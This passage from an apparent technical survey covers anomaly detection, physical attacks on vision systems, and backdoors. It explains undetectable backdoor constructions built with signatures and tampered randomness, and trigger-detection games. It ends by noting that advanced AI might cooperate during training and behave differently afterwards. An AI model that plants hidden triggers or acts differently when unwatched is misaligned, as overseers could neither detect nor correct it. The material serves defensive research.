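| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces (CelebA) | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
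|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Corrected for compression | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Ratio of two models | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
| Likelihood and number of directions | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |

Both older repairs did much worse than plain likelihood in the last column, where plain likelihood already worked. The newer method avoids this, but its figures are somewhat generous because they use the best pair of thresholds for each FPR. A designer could not choose that pair without examples of the foreign images. Faces also remain hard to detect. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 65.5% means catching about 14% of them at an FPR of 5%.

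The repairs differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about which foreign inputs will arrive. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that the best test in theory is the ratio *p*_in(*x*)/*p*_out(*x*), where *p*_out is the density of foreign inputs. Nobody knows *p*_out in advance, so designers use a substitute, such as a model of image backgrounds. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that all foreign images are equally likely.

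Kim and Yoon instead add random noise to each image before the flow scores it, because noise raises entropy. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant and λ is the image's highest similarity to any training image, as measured by a separate pretrained network. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which lowers their likelihood. This put the likelihoods in the expected order on ten pairs of collections. But the method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the picture. That noise depends on the picture only through λ, so setting a threshold on λ and dropping the flow might work as well.

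Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on how the data are written down. Suppose brightness *b* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If a camera stores *b*² instead, the density becomes 1/(2*b*). A dark pixel with *b* = 0.1 now has density 5, and a bright one with *b* = 0.9 has density 0.56, even though the pictures are the same. One can even store the data so that every input has the same density. A density detector therefore relies on an assumption about the right way to represent an image, and better training can't supply that assumption.

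*Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons for these failures as unresolved and notes that image complexity can't explain failures between equally complex collections. For a classifier already in use, reading its activations may be the more practical safeguard. The tuned Mahalanobis detector described earlier caught 96% of house numbers at a false positive rate of 5%. That result may not carry over to other kinds of foreign images, since a monitor can do well on one kind and badly on another (*Monitizer*, 2024).

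### Rotations, stickers and projections

Most tests of detectors assume an attacker who edits pixels slightly. Evtimov and colleagues studied deployed systems and concluded that most of the relevant attackers can't make such edits and don't need to keep their changes small. These attackers can instead put something in front of the camera. Researchers have misled face recognition with specially designed glasses frames and road-sign classifiers with stickers. Others made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around the road.

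Nalisnick and colleagues mention that rotating a handwritten digit can make a network assign it to another class with high confidence. The rotation doesn't mislead a human reader, but it is a huge change by the usual measures because some pixels along the digit's edge go from black to white, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. Hardening a network at that budget, or training a detector on such small changes, gives no assurance that either will handle rotations.

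Whether an anomaly detector catches a rotated image or a sticker on a sign depends on its training data. A detector trained on upright digits may well reject a digit lying on its side. One trained on holiday photos may accept a rotated image because those photos were taken at many angles, and one trained on street scenes may accept a sign with stickers because many signs in its training data have them. A convincing projection of a stop sign produces an ordinary image, and the label "stop sign" is correct. The car's mistake is to stop for a sign that isn't physically there, and a detector that examines only the image has little chance of preventing it.

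Training the network on rotated images helps protect it against rotations, but only at the angles used. For video, Evtimov and colleagues suggest watching for labels that change from frame to frame, because they noticed that physical attacks often work in some frames and fail in others. This could help against stickers, but a realistic projection could produce the same wrong label in every frame. A second type of sensor is more promising against projections, since a radar or laser scanner would detect no solid sign where the camera shows one. Researchers have built objects that fool laser scanners, but these are more conspicuous and harder to make.

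Such measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Nobody can measure their robust accuracy in the usual sense, because there is no agreed list of the changes an attacker may make. Retraining on examples of a known attack often stops it, but attackers then look for another.

### Triggers planted in the network

A backdoor is a fault that someone put in the network on purpose, unlike the accidental faults from training that the attacks described so far use. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants.

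*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. The company can then sell applicants a service that changes a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network always approves the loan. Those digits also vary among ordinary applications, so an anomaly detector would be unlikely to reject the altered one.

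Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be impossible to find in practice. Their first construction works with any network and uses digital signatures, which require a secret key to produce and a public key to check. The company adds a part that treats some of the network's input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the network's usual output.

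Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the tampered network and the original differ, so testing can't reveal the backdoor. Seeing other people's altered applications also doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the construction doesn't hide the added part from someone who reads the network's code.

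Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and a preliminary version covers another one-layer type. It is not known whether a similar backdoor would survive the full training of a deep network.

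The second result also limits robustness certification. Every input to the tampered network has a nearby altered version that the network mislabels. Even if honest training produced a perfectly robust network, no efficient procedure could certify its robustness, because that procedure would also distinguish it from the tampered network and expose the backdoor, which the proof rules out.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three safeguards that don't require finding the backdoor.

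- **Verified training.** The company proves that it followed the procedure, and the bank supplies the random numbers or checks where they came from. This makes training more expensive, and it works only if the bank already knows which procedure it wants.
- **Further training.** The bank trains the network a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. But anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that this kind of training leaves completely unchanged.
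- **Smoothing.** The bank runs the network on noisy copies of each input, as in randomised smoothing. This neutralises triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but a company that knows the noise level can plan a larger trigger.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Judging whether a given input activates a backdoor is easier than finding the backdoor in the network. In the signature construction, anyone who extracts the public key from the network can check an incoming application for a valid signature, though they could never produce one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the task of judging individual inputs as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

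1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function *f*\* that gives *x*\* a different label but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

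When a backdoor trigger comes from the same distribution as clean inputs, a detector that examines only the input can do no better than guess. The defender also has to use the function the network computes.

Drawing *x*\* at random after the attacker chooses *f* gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could see *x*\* first, the original function could have a special exception at *x*\*, and the tampered one could have its exception somewhere else. The defender would then see a function with an exception at a random point in both cases, and could not tell them apart.

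A defender with unlimited computing time can relearn the function. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the received function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the suspect input's label. At least four times in five, a sample this small contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the received function's label.

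How well this works depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender wins with a probability of at least 1 − 15*d*ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If it affects one in 1,000, an attacker can limit any defender's chance of winning to almost exactly 50%. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions or more. When *d* is one million, the bound guarantees 98.5% only if the backdoor affects at most one input in a billion.

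The general method takes far too long to run, but there is a fast version for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently. For some types, recognising the trigger is even easier than learning the function. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which checks the input one bit at a time until it reaches a "leaf" that gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking *k* different bits receives a fraction 2^(−*k*) of them.

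Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1% risk of error. The defender then rejects any input that lands in a leaf reached by at most 1 in 100,000 inputs. Such a leaf is at least 17 questions deep.

- **False alarms.** Even if all 1,000 leaves were this rare, together they would receive at most 1% of clean inputs.
- **Missed triggers.** The trigger was a random input, so there is at least a 99% chance that its leaf in the original tree was not rare. All inputs that share the trigger's leaf in both trees change their label along with it. If the trigger's leaf in the tampered tree were common too, these inputs would make up more than 1 in 10 billion of the total. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs than this must therefore put the trigger in a rare leaf, where the check finds it.

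The check runs the tree only once and needs no training examples, whereas any learning method needs many. But it works only if all inputs are equally likely, which isn't true of photographs, and it relies on counting leaves, which neural networks don't have.

Many activation detectors look for units that respond in unusual ways. Christiano and colleagues present a counterexample to this approach by Thomas Read, a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to a single input, which is about one in a billion if the formula takes 30 bits. On random inputs, each possible combination of signals at a gate occurs at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checks the gates one at a time finds nothing odd when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active almost only on the trigger, but nobody knows how to do this for neural networks in general.

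Detecting such inputs isn't always possible for programs in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an attacker can use logical circuits of any reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, along with a form of obfuscation that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. As with the limits on prompt filters, someone has to build the bad case deliberately, and the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

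Real attackers also differ from the one in the game because they can choose their trigger. If they carelessly choose something that never occurs in clean photographs, such as a yellow square, an ordinary anomaly detector may flag it. A common trigger, such as a red car, would not look unusual to the detector, but the backdoor would then also respond to innocent pictures of red cars, so routine testing would be more likely to reveal it.

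Christiano and colleagues are ultimately interested in advanced AI systems that learn, without any attacker, to cooperate during training and behave differently when they notice that training is over. The trigger is then not drawn at random, so the guarantees do not apply, and relearning the function might reproduce the problem. They see more promise in checks like the one for decision trees, which examine how the model reached its answer, but they have few examples so far.
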